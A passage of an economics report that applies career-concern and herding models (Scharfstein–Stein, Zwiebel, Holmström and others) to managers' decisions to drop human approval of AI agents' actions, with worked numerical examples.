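# Career Concerns, Herding and Shared Blame in Corporate Decisions to Automate

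## The question, the terms and what would count as evidence

In economics, career concerns are a manager's interest in how a decision will affect other people's opinion of the manager's ability, and so the manager's job, pay and prospects. Economists have modelled them since the early 1980s, mostly to explain how hard people work and which investments they choose. Career concerns also bear on companies' current decisions about delegation to AI, which means letting an AI system take an action that a person used to take or approve.

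Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to prepare payments to suppliers, and a clerk approves each payment before the money leaves. The finance manager is allowed to drop the approval step, and two rivals have already dropped theirs, but the manager's own trial suggests that the clerk still catches errors worth catching. If the manager drops the step anyway and the agent pays a large sum to a fraudster, the board will want an explanation. The manager can say that the whole trade works this way, which the first firm to drop the step could not have said. Do managers take this excuse into account when they decide, and does it work when they need it?

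### Failing in company

In 1936, Keynes made a similar point about professional investors in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. He wrote that, according to worldly wisdom, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He was describing long-term investors who answer to a committee, a board or a bank, and who make investments that most people consider rash. Success only confirms the committee's belief that the investor is rash, and an investor who fails in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely, receives little mercy. The finance manager's excuse requires a weaker claim. It works if boards forgive conventional failure, even if they also reward unconventional success.

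Keynes had made a similar remark about bankers in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931). He wrote that a "sound" banker is one who, when ruined, is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him, rather than one who foresees danger and avoids it. But the same essay attributed that year's crisis mainly to an enormous change in the value of money, which individual bankers did not cause and very few people foresaw. If he was right, individual bankers did not deserve blame for that part of the loss, so shared blame, meaning a lighter judgement for a shared failure, can be reasonable.

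Corporate buyers have their own version, "no one ever got fired for buying IBM." Its origin is obscure. The earliest printed use in Barry Popik's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM/Microsoft/gold*, a web page that collects appearances of the phrase, is from *Mini-Micro Systems* magazine in 1978, where it already counts as conventional wisdom. A Dallas newspaper called it a 20-year-old adage in 1985, which would take it back to about 1965, but Popik lists nothing in print from those years. Two sources, neither of them strong, discuss whether IBM itself used the line. Horsfall (2018), in *In memorium*, a mailing-list post, could find no hard evidence that IBM's founder, Thomas J. Watson, ever said it. IP Glossary's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM [computers]* repeats the allegation that IBM's salesmen used it on wavering customers in the 1960s and 70s, and adds that IBM never seems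 to have put it in an advertisement.

In *Reason based Choice Among Group and Individual Investors in the Stock Market*, Barber, Heath and Odean treat the saying as a description of an agency problem, the conflict that arises when one person decides with another's money. They say information systems managers often bought expensive IBM machines, although cheaper ones were probably as good, because the purchase protected them if anything went wrong. Popik gives a more charitable reading, that IBM's competitors often carried greater risks. A buyer who avoided those risks may have served the firm as well as themselves. The saying is not enough to show which reading is right, because the people who repeated it had not counted how many buyers were dismissed.

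### How a career depends on an inference

Bengt Holmström gave career concerns their standard mathematical form in a paper of 1982, which reached a wide readership when a journal published it as *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In the basic model nobody knows how able a manager is, and that includes the manager. Each period the firm's result is

y = θ + a + e

where θ is the manager's ability, a is effort and e is luck. The market (the employers who might want this manager) sees y but none of its three parts. It starts with an estimate m of ability, held with precision h, where a higher h means less doubt. Luck averages zero and has precision k, where a higher k means that results are less noisy. The market works out how much effort a* a sensible manager would have made, subtracts it from the result, and revises its estimate to

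m′ = (h·m + k·(y − a*)) / (h + k)

The next wage follows m′, the new estimate. Suppose the market's earlier estimate was 10, h and k are equal, and the result net of expected effort is 14. The new estimate is then 12. If the manager had slacked by 2 units, the net result would have been 12 and the new estimate 11, because the market cannot see the slacking and attributes the shortfall to lower ability.

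The manager has an incentive to work because one more unit of effort today raises tomorrow's estimate by k/(h + k). In a two-period version, the manager works until the cost of the last unit equals that fraction, discounted for the wait. The market expects this effort and isn't misled by it, but would judge the manager less able if the effort stopped. The incentive is strong early in a career, when h is low, and fades as the manager's record grows and each new result moves the estimate less. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in this part of the mathematics and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

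Concern for reputation makes people work without a bonus, but Holmström's paper shows that it can also harm the firm. The manager cares about the return on their own reputation, while the firm cares about its financial return, and the two may be only weakly related. Whether career motives help or harm the firm depends on how well these returns align. They may well be poorly aligned when a manager decides to drop a human check, because the firm bears the loss from a bad payment while the manager is affected only by what the board infers from it.

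The basic model has one manager and nobody to copy. Peers enter once luck has a part that hits every firm at once, for example a flaw in an AI model that the whole trade uses. A board that can see other firms' results will subtract the common part, a practice called relative performance evaluation. If one firm loses 8 million while its peers lose nothing, the board has 8 million to explain. If its peers lose 7 million each, it has 1 million. The subtraction is fair where no manager could have avoided the common loss. It is less fair where each manager chose the exposure by dropping the same check, since the board then forgives the choice along with the bad luck, and a manager who foresees this has a reason to choose what the others chose. (Scharfstein and Stein's model of two managers, which formalises copying for reputation, rests on a related inference about correlated mistakes.)

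### Four reasons to copy

If the finance manager follows the two rivals, reputation is only one possible motive. Hirshleifer and Teoh's (2001) review of research on imitation in finance, *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, first excludes cases where people act alike because the same outside event reached each of them separately. For example, companies that drop approval steps in the month when a software supplier releases a better agent may be responding to the release rather than copying one another. With such cases excluded, four main motives remain for a decision like the finance manager's.

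Reputational herding means copying peers against one's own information to protect one's reputation. For example, a manager might believe a clerk is worth keeping but still automate the job, as peers have, because being wrong alone would look worse than being wrong with them.

Informational herding means copying peers because their choices reveal what they know. It can be rational and still lead firms to the wrong decision. Suppose that dropping the check is equally likely to be a good or a bad idea, and that each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. The first firm follows its trial. The second firm also follows its own trial, unless it contradicts the first firm's choice, in which case the second firm tosses a coin. If both drop the check, a third firm whose own trial went badly should still put the odds at 5 to 4 in favour of dropping it, so it follows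 them. Other firms therefore can't infer the third firm's trial result from its choice, and every later firm is in the same position as the third. Economists call this an informational cascade. When dropping the check is a bad idea, the first two firms will still both drop it in two cases out of nine, and every later firm will follow. In half of those cases, only the first firm's trial was misleading, and the second firm dropped the check because of the coin toss.

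Competitive pressure means adopting something because rivals who have it would otherwise take the company's customers or reduce its margins. If rivals can now pay suppliers within a minute and get discounts for doing so, the manager may have to follow, regardless of the effect on anyone's reputation.

The last motive is the expectation of rescue. A government may let one firm fail but feel obliged to save a whole industry, a problem banking economists call "too many to fail". A firm that takes the same risks as its rivals is more likely to fail at the same time as they do, and so more likely to have public money cover part of its loss. The rescue benefits the firm and its creditors, but the manager may still lose their job.

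| Reason for copying | Where it should be strongest | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational herding | Where a board sees the manager's choice and also what peers chose | A secure reputation, or a board that looks at how the manager decided |
| Informational herding | Where the firm's own evidence is thin and its rivals seem well informed | Good public evidence, including one well-reported failure |
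| Competitive pressure | Where the check is slow or costly and customers switch easily | A rule that makes every rival keep the check |
| Expectation of rescue | Where many large firms in an essential industry share the risk | A believable refusal to rescue |

Some of these predictions come from existing models. Hirshleifer and Teoh stress that cascades are fragile because everyone in one understands that it rests on little information, so a small public shock can reverse a popular and long-standing choice. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which models decision makers in firms, finds that those with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome harms them less. It also finds that herding is more likely when experts' information is highly correlated.

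In practice, a manager will have several motives at once, and counting adopters cannot separate them, but finer comparisons might. Suppose the manager learns that neither rival ran a trial before dropping the check. The rivals' choices then carry almost no information, so a manager who was copying them for information should stop, while one who was copying them for cover against blame has no reason to stop as long as the board still sees two rivals doing the same thing. It might also help to compare employed managers with owner-managers, who face just as much competition but have no employer to impress, though lenders and customers may still judge them.

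### What dropping the human check can mean

In this report, human oversight requires a person with the ability, time and authority to review, stop or reverse what an automated system does. Companies loosen it in several ways, most of which they don't announce.

- Approval before action: a person signs off each action before it takes effect. This is the finance manager's clerk.
- Approval of exceptions: the system acts alone unless something flags the case for a person.
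- Sampling: a person checks a fraction of the actions. A clerk who reads one payment in fifty will learn the usual error rate and will miss any particular bad payment 98% of the time.
- Review afterwards: a person reads the record later. This is adequate where the firm can undo the action, and much less so once the money has gone.
- Approval without reading: a person still clicks on every action but has no time to examine any. A clerk with 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

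TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, a trade-press article, describes firms at both ends of this list. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the technology company Cognizant, said that people there must sign off on transactions that an agent initiates, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics. As trust grows, the company is moving towards agents that act alone and call in a person for unusual cases, and sometimes a second agent decides which cases are unusual. Dan Leiva, who runs an advisory firm, called "human in the loop" a meaningless phrase in most companies, like a form that people sign without reading. He added that reviewers must be able to stop the system without penalty, or none of them will do it. Reviewers therefore have career concerns, as the managers above them do.

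The last item on the list makes evidence hard to gather. If a company's clerk approves 400 payments a day without reading them, the company will truthfully report in a survey that a person approves every payment. It has given up oversight without changing its procedure, and it can still blame the clerk when a payment goes wrong. Its rivals could copy the practice without any outsider noticing.

### Three claims and a rival

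The suspicion about managers and AI contains three separate claims:

1. Managers copy their peers when they delegate to AI.
2. They do so to protect their reputations.
3. Boards, courts and regulators punish a manager less for failing alongside peers than for failing alone.

The claim that managers copy each other is the easiest to test. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers tell a randomly chosen group of firms what their rivals are doing, then compare their decisions with those of firms that weren't told. Because the groups are random, a shared supplier could not explain a difference between them. Adoption dates are weaker evidence, for the reason Hirshleifer and Teoh give.

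Motive is much harder to establish, because it requires evidence that the manager had contrary information and set it aside, or that copying rises and falls with what the manager personally stands to lose. Internal documents can provide the first kind of evidence, but usually only after a disaster has led to an investigation. Without either kind, a case in which everyone moved together is equally good evidence for informational herding and for competitive pressure.

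To test whether managers are punished less when they fail together, we have to compare managers whose failures were of similar size, some of whom failed alone and some alongside others. The outcome has to be personal, such as dismissal, lost pay, legal liability or trouble finding the next job, because a fine on the company tells us little about the manager. Failing together can also lead to more punishment, since a failure across a whole industry draws in legislators and prosecutors who might ignore a single firm's failure. The claim about motive could be true even if this one is false, because managers act on the punishment they expect, and they may be mistaken about it.

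Other models support the rival claim that career concerns make managers too cautious. Dropping the approval step is visible, and so is a bad payment afterwards, which reflects on the judgement of whoever dropped the step. Keeping the clerk means paying a salary and accepting some delay every year, but boards don't hold inquiries into those losses. On this view, a manager who fears for their career will keep the check well after the evidence favours removing it.

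In both views, the manager wants to avoid standing out, but the views differ on which choice stands out. While most of the trade still employs a clerk, keeping one is the conventional choice. Once enough rivals have automated, a manager who still employs one has to explain the expense, so the same fear becomes a reason to automate. Career concerns could therefore produce a long delay and then a rush. That pattern would not be enough to identify career concerns as the cause, because Hirshleifer and Teoh report that models of purely informational copying also generate long waits that end in sudden joint action. Better evidence would come from managers whose own trials went well before any rival had automated. If they kept the clerk anyway, fear for their careers is a plausible reason, although legal liability might explain some of it.

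## Scharfstein and Stein's model of managers who copy each other

The standard model of reputational herding comes from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990). They showed that copying other managers can be rational for a manager even though it harms society, which loses out because the information the manager ignores never affects a decision. Managers in this model influence their reputations only through their choices, whereas those in Holmström's model do so by working harder.

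In the original model, managers decide whether to invest. Below, "investing" means removing human review, as when a finance manager stops requiring a clerk to approve each payment, and "not investing" means keeping the review.

### The set-up

Anna and Ben are finance managers at rival wholesalers. Events happen in this order:

1. Removing review is either a good idea at both firms or a bad idea at both. Nobody knows which.
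2. Each manager is either able or less able. Nobody knows this either, including the managers themselves, which is most plausible early in a career.
3. Each manager privately gets a signal, for example the result of a trial, which favours either removing the review or keeping it.
4. Anna decides. Ben sees her decision but not her trial, and then makes his own.
5. Everyone learns whether removal was a good idea, and the labour market revises its estimate of each manager's ability.

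The managers care only about that last estimate. They get no share of the savings and bear none of the losses.

An able manager's signal is right more often than not, while a less able manager's is noise. Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that able managers tend to make the same mistakes. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding*, a set of slides about the model, that able managers all see part of the same truth, whereas the noise one less able manager sees is unrelated to the noise another sees. Two able managers might both notice that an AI agent handles ordinary invoices well, and both miss a kind of fraud that nobody could have predicted. Two less able managers would misread their trials in unrelated ways.

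### What the market would infer from honest choices

Suppose removing the review is equally likely to work or fail, and half of all managers are able. An able manager's trial is right 80% of the time, and two able managers' trials always agree. A less able manager's trial is no better than a coin toss. Anna has removed the review, but Ben's own trial indicates that he should keep it.

Suppose also that the market takes every choice as honest, so it assumes that anyone who removes the review had a favourable trial and anyone who keeps it had an unfavourable one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Ben is able is then the probability of what the market saw in the cases where he is able, divided by its probability in all cases. The four combinations of ability are equally likely, so we can add up the columns below. Each entry is the probability of the two choices, given who is able and whether removal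 works.

| | Both remove, removal works | Both remove, removal fails | Only Anna removes, removal works | Only Anna removes, removal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both able | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ben able | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Only Anna able | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Neither able | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total where Ben is able | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
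| Chance that Ben is able | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

In the column where both managers remove and removal works, the first entry is 0.80 because two able managers always get the same result, which is right 80% of the time. (If their trials were independent, the entry would be 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.) If only Ben is able, his trial favours removal with probability 0.8 and Anna's does so with probability 0.5, which gives 0.40. The figure is the same if only Anna is able. If neither is able, each trial favours removal with probability 0.5, which gives 0.25. The four entries add up to 1.85, and the two in which Ben is able add up to 1.20, so the probability that he is able is 1.20 / 1.85, or 0.65.

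Disagreeing puts Ben under suspicion whatever happens later, mainly because of the zeros in the first row. They show that two able managers never disagree in this example, so a disagreement proves that at least one of the two is less able.

Ben has to decide before he knows the outcome. The last two columns both total 0.75, so his trial and Anna's cancel out and the odds are even. If he copies her, the market will rate him at 0.65 or 0.46 with equal probability, an average of 0.56. If he follows his own trial, his rating will be 0.13 or 0.53, an average of 0.33. He therefore prefers to copy her, although he thinks removal is as likely to fail as to work.

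With the same figures, the market judges a failed manager less harshly if a peer made the same mistake and more harshly if the peer avoided it. A manager with no peer would be judged able with probability 0.29 after a failure, since an able manager is wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and a less able one with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.10/0.35 is 0.29. If both managers remove the review and fail, the probability is 0.46 for each. If only one removes it and fails, the probability for that manager is 0.13, because being alone and wrong is equally damaging whichever choice was wrong. The market's leniency after a joint failure is justified because two able managers are wrong together a fifth of the time, which makes the failure fairly weak evidence against either of them.

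### Why the copier's reputation stays at 0.5

The figure of 0.56 can't last, because it depends on the market believing that Ben's choice reflects the result of his trial. Ben removes the review whatever the result, since a trial that favoured removal would have given him even more reason to do so. A market that understands his incentives will work this out.

Once it does, Ben's choice reveals nothing about his trial result, so the market can't compare that result with the outcome. Its estimate of his ability stays at 0.5, where it started, whether removal works or fails. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which managers with different information all act alike and nobody can gain by changing course.

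So copying protects Ben's reputation without improving it. Nobody dissents in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the market would think of someone who did. If the market would take dissent as an honest report of an unfavourable trial, Ben's expected reputation is 0.33 if he dissents, compared with a certain 0.5 if he copies. Dissenting would give him even odds of gaining 0.03, to reach 0.53, if he is right, or losing 0.37 if he is wrong.

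Unlike Ben, Anna has nobody to copy, and her best course is to follow her trial, so her choice reveals what she knew. She rises to 0.62 if removal works and falls to 0.29 if it fails. When both firms lose money, her reputation suffers and Ben stays at 0.5. The 0.46 that each would get from a trusting market understates how well the copier does, and being copied does not protect the leader. If companies behave this way, the first firm in a trade to remove a check needs some motive other than shared blame.

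Whether the copying harms Ben's firm depends on how much removing the review could save or lose. Suppose it saves 1 million if it works and costs 1.7 million if it fails. Anna's favourable trial raises the chance of success to 65%, so her firm can expect to gain 55,000. Ben has two conflicting trials, which leave the chance at 50%, so his firm can expect to lose 350,000 if he removes the review. He removes it anyway, though an owner in his place would keep it. If failure cost only 0.6 million, an owner at even odds would also remove the review, having learned from Anna's choice, which would be informational herding.

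Moreno de Barreda points out that Ben could equally well do the opposite of Anna every time, since that would also reveal nothing about his trial. The manager neither gains nor loses from the choice itself, so its meaning depends on how the market interprets it, and Scharfstein and Stein had to assume the interpretation that was better for the firm. The prediction that Ben's choice will reveal nothing about his trial is therefore firmer than the prediction that he will copy Anna.

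### Ottaviani and Sørensen's correction

Scharfstein and Stein wrote that herding requires able managers' prediction errors to be "at least partially correlated with each other". This seems correct in the example. Suppose two able managers' trials are each right 80% of the time, but their errors are independent. The market then rates Ben at 0.62 if he is right and 0.29 if he is wrong, whatever Anna chose. With even odds of being right, he can expect a rating of 0.45 whether he copies her or dissents, so he gains nothing by copying and may as well follow his own trial.

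Ten years later, Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this exact tie came from a different assumption. Scharfstein and Stein had required that a signal, taken by itself, tell managers nothing about their own ability. In symbols,

z = αp + (1 − α)q

where α is the chance that removal works, p is the chance that an able manager's trial favours removal when it works, q is the chance that it does so when removal fails, and z is the chance that a less able manager's trial favours removal. The left side is how often less able managers get a favourable trial, and the right side is how often able managers do. With p at 0.8, q at 0.2 and z at 0.5, the two sides are equal only if α is exactly 0.5.

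Suppose instead that the chance that removal works is 0.6 and that errors are still independent. Anna's and Ben's trials still cancel out, but Ben now returns to 0.6 instead of even odds. He can expect 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.29, or 0.48, if he copies, and 0.42 if he dissents. He therefore copies, even though able managers no longer share their mistakes. With the stakes used above, his firm can expect to lose 80,000 as a result.

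Ottaviani and Sørensen objected to the condition for several reasons. It holds at only one value of α, and they could find no clear purpose for it in the model. It also can't hold for both managers, because Ben's view of the odds changes once he has seen Anna's choice. Nor does it rule out herding in general. They added a third kind of signal, equivalent to an inconclusive trial, and found that the second manager could still ignore his own information when the condition held and errors were independent, as long as inconclusive results weren't too common.

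Reputational herding is therefore more widespread than the 1990 paper claimed, but managers copy for a different reason when they don't share mistakes. With independent errors, the market rates a failed manager at 0.29 whether or not the peer also failed, so there is no shared blame. Ben copies Anna because the market rewards managers for being right, and her choice has changed his estimate of which option is right. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that in this simple case the mechanics are exactly those of an informational cascade. Shared mistakes add a separate reward for agreement itself. Moreno de Barreda ends her slides by asking whether copying without shared mistakes is really herding.

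In the original example, where α is 0.5 and able managers share their mistakes, Ben copies Anna whatever she decides. When errors are independent, he ignores his own trial only if Anna chose what people already thought was more likely to be right. Otherwise he follows his own evidence. So when α is 0.6, he ignores his trial only if she has removed the review, and when α is 0.4, only if she has kept it.

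Ottaviani and Sørensen also identified situations where herding still requires correlated errors. One is where the firms' outcomes are independent. If removal can work at Anna's firm and fail at Ben's for unrelated reasons, he learns nothing about his own prospects from her choice, and only correlated errors would give him a reason to follow her. Ottaviani and Sørensen didn't find this case very appealing, because it's unclear why managers facing unrelated problems would make correlated errors.

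Another case is when managers know something about their own ability. Suppose Ben has private reasons to think he is better than the average manager. With the numbers used here, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas imply that he stops copying once he puts his chance of being able above 0.55 if errors are independent, or above 0.67 if able managers share their mistakes. Shared mistakes therefore matter most for moderately confident managers, who would otherwise trust their own trials.

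### Does the outcome become visible?

In the model, everyone eventually learns whether removing the clerks was a good idea, even if nobody tried it. In real companies, if Anna and Ben both keep their clerks, neither will find out what would have happened without them. If Ben keeps his and Anna doesn't, the market can judge him only by what happens at her firm, and only if her firm discloses it.

The model implies that a manager has more to fear from disagreeing when nobody will ever learn the outcome. Suppose errors are independent and α is 0.5, so that Ben is indifferent when the outcome is public. If the outcome stays hidden, a market that takes choices as honest can judge Ben only by whether he agrees with Anna. Able managers are right more often, so they agree with each other more often than less able managers do. The market would therefore rate Ben at 0.54 for agreeing and 0.45 for disagreeing,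 which gives him a reason to copy. Oprea (2016), in the undergraduate paper *How will they fare on "Judgment Day"?*, adapts the model and similarly argues that the longer it takes to show who was right, the more a professional's reputation depends on agreeing with others. The paper offers no data, but its theory follows naturally from the original model.

A large theft becomes known inside the company within days, but a small rise in duplicate payments may take an audit to find, and it may be impossible to tell whether a clerk would have stopped them. The model predicts more copying among managers in the second case.

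Managers also share blame only when a loss hits many firms together. In the model, if removing the review is a bad idea, everyone who removed it is shown to be wrong at the same time. Suppose instead that it is a bad idea because each firm without a clerk has a 10% chance per year of losing a large sum to fraud. If these losses are independent, then in a year when Ben's firm is defrauded, a given rival that also removed its clerk has a 90% chance of avoiding such a loss. A board that looks mainly at results will treat Ben as having failed alone, even though other managers made the same choice.

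Managers may also have some control over when a failure becomes public. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue in *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* that managers may delay abandoning failing projects until an industry-wide shock forces even good managers to abandon some of theirs. A manager whose AI agent had been making bad payments could similarly wait until a fault at the supplier became public, then bring back the clerk when other managers did. If many did so, investigators would overestimate how many failures had a common cause.

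### Can anyone see what the others chose?

Ben has to see Anna's choice, and the market has to see both choices. Companies meet the first requirement more easily. Ben might hear from a software supplier, a consultant or a former colleague that Anna's firm has dropped its approval step, while his board hears nothing. He could still use her choice as information, but it wouldn't protect him from blame unless he could prove, after a failure, that she had made it.

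In a market that took choices as honest, the board would rate a manager who removed his check and failed at 0.46 if it knew that the rival had done the same and also failed, 0.29 if it had no idea what rivals did, and 0.13 if it believed that the rival had kept its check. A manager who wants protection from blame should therefore prefer choices that outsiders can see, and might well collect evidence of what peers do. Surveys and consultants' benchmarks would be useful for this even if they did not help him decide.

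Public documents give only a rough idea of what companies have done. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, searched investment institutions' filings for AI-related terms and report that all of the 50 largest now mention AI, up from about a quarter in 2016. A board could use this to show that AI is normal in the industry, but it couldn't tell from these mentions whether a person still approves what the system does, which is the choice that matters here.

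### Do able managers share their mistakes?

Scharfstein and Stein's model assumes that able managers share errors of judgement more than less able managers do. Here, those errors would be about whether to remove the review. The fact that many companies buy AI from the same few suppliers does not show that this assumption fits AI better than it fits most investments. A flaw in a shared AI system would affect everyone who relies on it, whether their managers are able or not.

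To show why, the example can be changed so that two less able managers also get identical trial results, perhaps because both accept the same supplier's demonstration. Everything else stays the same. Agreement is no longer a sign of ability, because two less able managers agree just as reliably as two able ones. The bottom row of the table becomes 0.57, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.80. Copying now gives Ben an average of 0.45 and dissent gives him 0.50, so he does better by following his own trial. He is still judged less harshly for failing with Anna than for failing alone (0.33 against 0.20), but the difference is no longer enough to make him copy.

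Shared suppliers could therefore make managers more or less likely to copy each other. If the best managers all run careful tests, and those tests all miss the same rare failure, the original reasoning holds. If weak managers all rely on the same sales material, agreeing with them is little evidence of ability, and a market that knows this shouldn't reward it. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how managers evaluate these systems, not just on how similar the systems are. The evidence that correlated information increases herding comes from other professions. Graham (1999), for example, found this effect among writers of investment newsletters.

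### A 2026 model with a career-concern term

Meng and Chen applied the idea to AI directly, in a model of asset managers. Their main subject is how AI erodes the profits it was bought to produce. When many funds use similar systems trained on similar data, they find the same opportunities and trade them away. The systems in the model share part of their errors, while human analysts' errors are independent. Each institution then decides whether to adopt AI, and its payoff from adopting is

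excess returns − c + γ(φ − d)

Here c is the cost of adoption, φ is the share of all institutions that have adopted, and d is the institution's benchmark, such as the median adoption rate among its peers. The last term represents career concerns, an idea Meng and Chen credit to Scharfstein and Stein, and γ sets the strength of those concerns.

In Meng and Chen's "Red Queen" equilibrium, institutions keep spending on AI although it no longer earns them anything after costs. This equilibrium exists only if the career-concerns term, γ, is above a certain threshold. Career concerns also account for part of the adoption beyond what would be best for society.

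But Meng and Chen's model contains no able or less able managers and no labour market trying to tell them apart. Its investors get private signals about returns, but not about whether adopting AI is a good idea. Scharfstein and Stein derived the penalty for dissent from differences in ability, private signals about the decision itself and a market that judges the managers. Meng and Chen put a reward for conformity directly into the payoff, so their model can show what would follow if career concerns were strong, but not that they are strong. Their table of calibrated values includes the adoption rate, the similarity of AI systems and several other quantities, but not γ. They describe their empirical evidence as calibrated simulation and acknowledge that it doesn't establish causes.

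The form of the term is also odd, because a higher d lowers the payoff from adopting for a given φ. If d is the adoption rate among an institution's peers, the institution has less reason to adopt when more of its peers have done so, whereas the fear of deviating that Meng and Chen describe would give it more reason.

Adoption in this model means using AI to forecast returns or build portfolios. A fund could do either and still have a person approve every trade, so even a reliable estimate of γ would apply to adopting AI, not to removing human review. Meng and Chen set out ways to identify the effects of adoption on fund returns and the similarity of portfolios, using changes in the price of cloud computing and the release dates of large language models. To estimate γ, researchers would also need to know which managers lost their job or struggled to find another after adopting AI or refusing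 to, and how many of their peers had made the same choice.

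## Models in which career concerns produce caution or dissent

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the second manager copies the first whichever way the first decides, so the model is no reason to expect more automation rather than less. Other economists have used career concerns to explain why managers keep a method they know is worse, and why some deliberately contradict their peers.

### Why middling managers keep the standard method

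Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, showed that most managers may refuse an innovation that is better than the industry standard. A dislike of risk can't explain the refusal, because the innovation in his model "stochastically dominates" the standard, which means it is at least as likely to reach any given level of performance.

Managers in this model know how able they are. The market doesn't, so it judges them by their performance relative to their peers, which is most accurate for managers who use the same method as everyone else. If a manager removes the clerk when no peer has and then makes a loss, the market can't use other managers' results to tell how much of the loss was bad luck.

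An accurate comparison is most valuable to a manager who is barely good enough to keep the job. Suppose luck adds 4 to a firm's result or subtracts 4, with equal probability, under either method, and the new method also adds 1. The new method is then better for the firm and no riskier. Under the standard method, all firms have the same luck, so the board subtracts it and sees the manager's ability exactly. Under the new method, each firm's luck is its own, and the board can't distinguish it from ability. The board dismisses any manager who scores below zero.

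| Manager's ability | Score with the standard method | Score with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 11 or 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 or −1 |
| −2 | −2 | 3 or −5 |

The strongest manager is safe with either method and takes the better one. The weakest will certainly lose the job under the standard method, so an even chance of survival is an improvement. The middling manager is safe under the standard method and would accept an even risk of dismissal by leaving it. If the new method added more than 2, the middling manager would be safe there too. This fits another of Zwiebel's results, that most managers turn the innovation down when the expected improvement is small. (The example ignores what a board might infer from the choice of method itself.)

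Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, point out that success is always the best outcome in Zwiebel's model. Agreeing with peers has no value in itself. Managers use the same method as their peers because it lets the board compare their results more accurately, and they can lose that accuracy if their peers change methods. Suppose each firm's own luck typically moves its result by 1 million. The board can then estimate the luck common to the trade to within about 0.2 million from the average of 25 peers who use the same method, but only to within 1 million from a single peer. If most wholesalers remove their clerks, the accurate comparison will be among firms without clerks, and a middling manager who kept clerks for safety will have the same reason to remove them.

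*The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), a model of financial intermediaries, identifies conditions under which those with good reputations invest in private information and those with poor reputations herd. This result matches Zwiebel's for the strongest managers but not for the weakest. Zwiebel's weakest managers leave the herd because they know an accurate comparison would get them dismissed. Managers with poor reputations who don't expect dismissal have no such reason to gamble.

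### Visible failures and missed savings

Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, found that managers who want to build a reputation favour relatively safe projects. One possible reason is that boards notice failures more readily than missed savings. For example, if removing a clerk saves a firm 300,000 a year but creates a 10% chance per year of losing 1 million to fraud, the firm gains 200,000 a year on average. A manager might still keep the clerk, because a fraud could harm their reputation and forgoing the gain every year would not.

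Such caution isn't always bad for shareholders. Hirshleifer and Thakor's argument for this depends on the firm's debt. Suppose a company is worth 10 million and owes lenders 8 million, which leaves 2 million for the shareholders. It can take a gamble that will make it worth either 14 million or 4 million, with equal probability. The average is 9 million, so the gamble destroys value. But shareholders would get 6 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of 3 million, which is more than the 2 million they have now. The lenders would get 8 million or 4 million, an average of 6 million, so their expected loss of 2 million is larger than the company's expected loss of 1 million.

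Lenders who expect shareholders to want such gambles will lend less or charge more. A manager who fears a visible failure will turn the gamble down, even though shareholders hire and fire managers. Hirshleifer and Thakor conclude that shareholders can be better off with a cautious manager from the start, because the company can borrow more. In the wholesaler's case, a clerk who looks too expensive to shareholders may still be worth keeping once lenders' interests are counted. Career concerns may still produce too much or too little caution, because the manager is guarding against embarrassment rather than the lenders' losses.

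Managers can also be cautious for reasons unrelated to their careers. Replacing an approval step takes management time, which outsiders easily overlook when they call a rejected project profitable. A manager who has seen many trials also knows that the best results probably reflect luck as well as merit, and may sensibly discount them. That may be the only reason a manager keeps the clerk after one good trial.

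### Bold at first, stubborn later

Managers can also reveal their ability by how quickly they learn. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project. At first the manager exaggerates their own information to look like a fast learner. Later the manager becomes too conservative and won't change the investment when new information arrives.

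Suppose everyone believes that 20% of payments could safely go out without approval, and a manager's private trial suggests 80%. A manager whose trials are unreliable should move a quarter of the way from the common belief to the trial result, and exempt 35% of payments from approval. One whose trials are reliable should move three quarters of the way, to 65%. The market sees the percentage exempted but not the trial result, so a large change suggests that the manager has good information. The manager with the unreliable trial therefore has a reason to exempt more than 35%.

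A year later, new evidence suggests that the trade's figure of 20% was right. A manager whose first trial was reliable would seldom need a large correction, so cutting the exemption from 65% to 30% would amount to admitting that the first trial was unreliable. The manager therefore makes a smaller cut, or none. A manager who loudly defended the clerks in the first year would be just as slow to give them up in the second.

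Prendergast and Stole derived these distortions purely from the market's attempt to learn how competent the manager is, without relying on bonuses that encourage gambling or penalties that discourage it. "Young" and "old" describe time spent on the project, so a 60-year-old chief financial officer who arrived last month counts as young. If the model is right, companies' largest increases and reductions in human oversight should come soon after a new manager takes over, because that manager has no earlier decision to defend and has a reputation for fast learning to build.

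### When it pays to be the only one who was right

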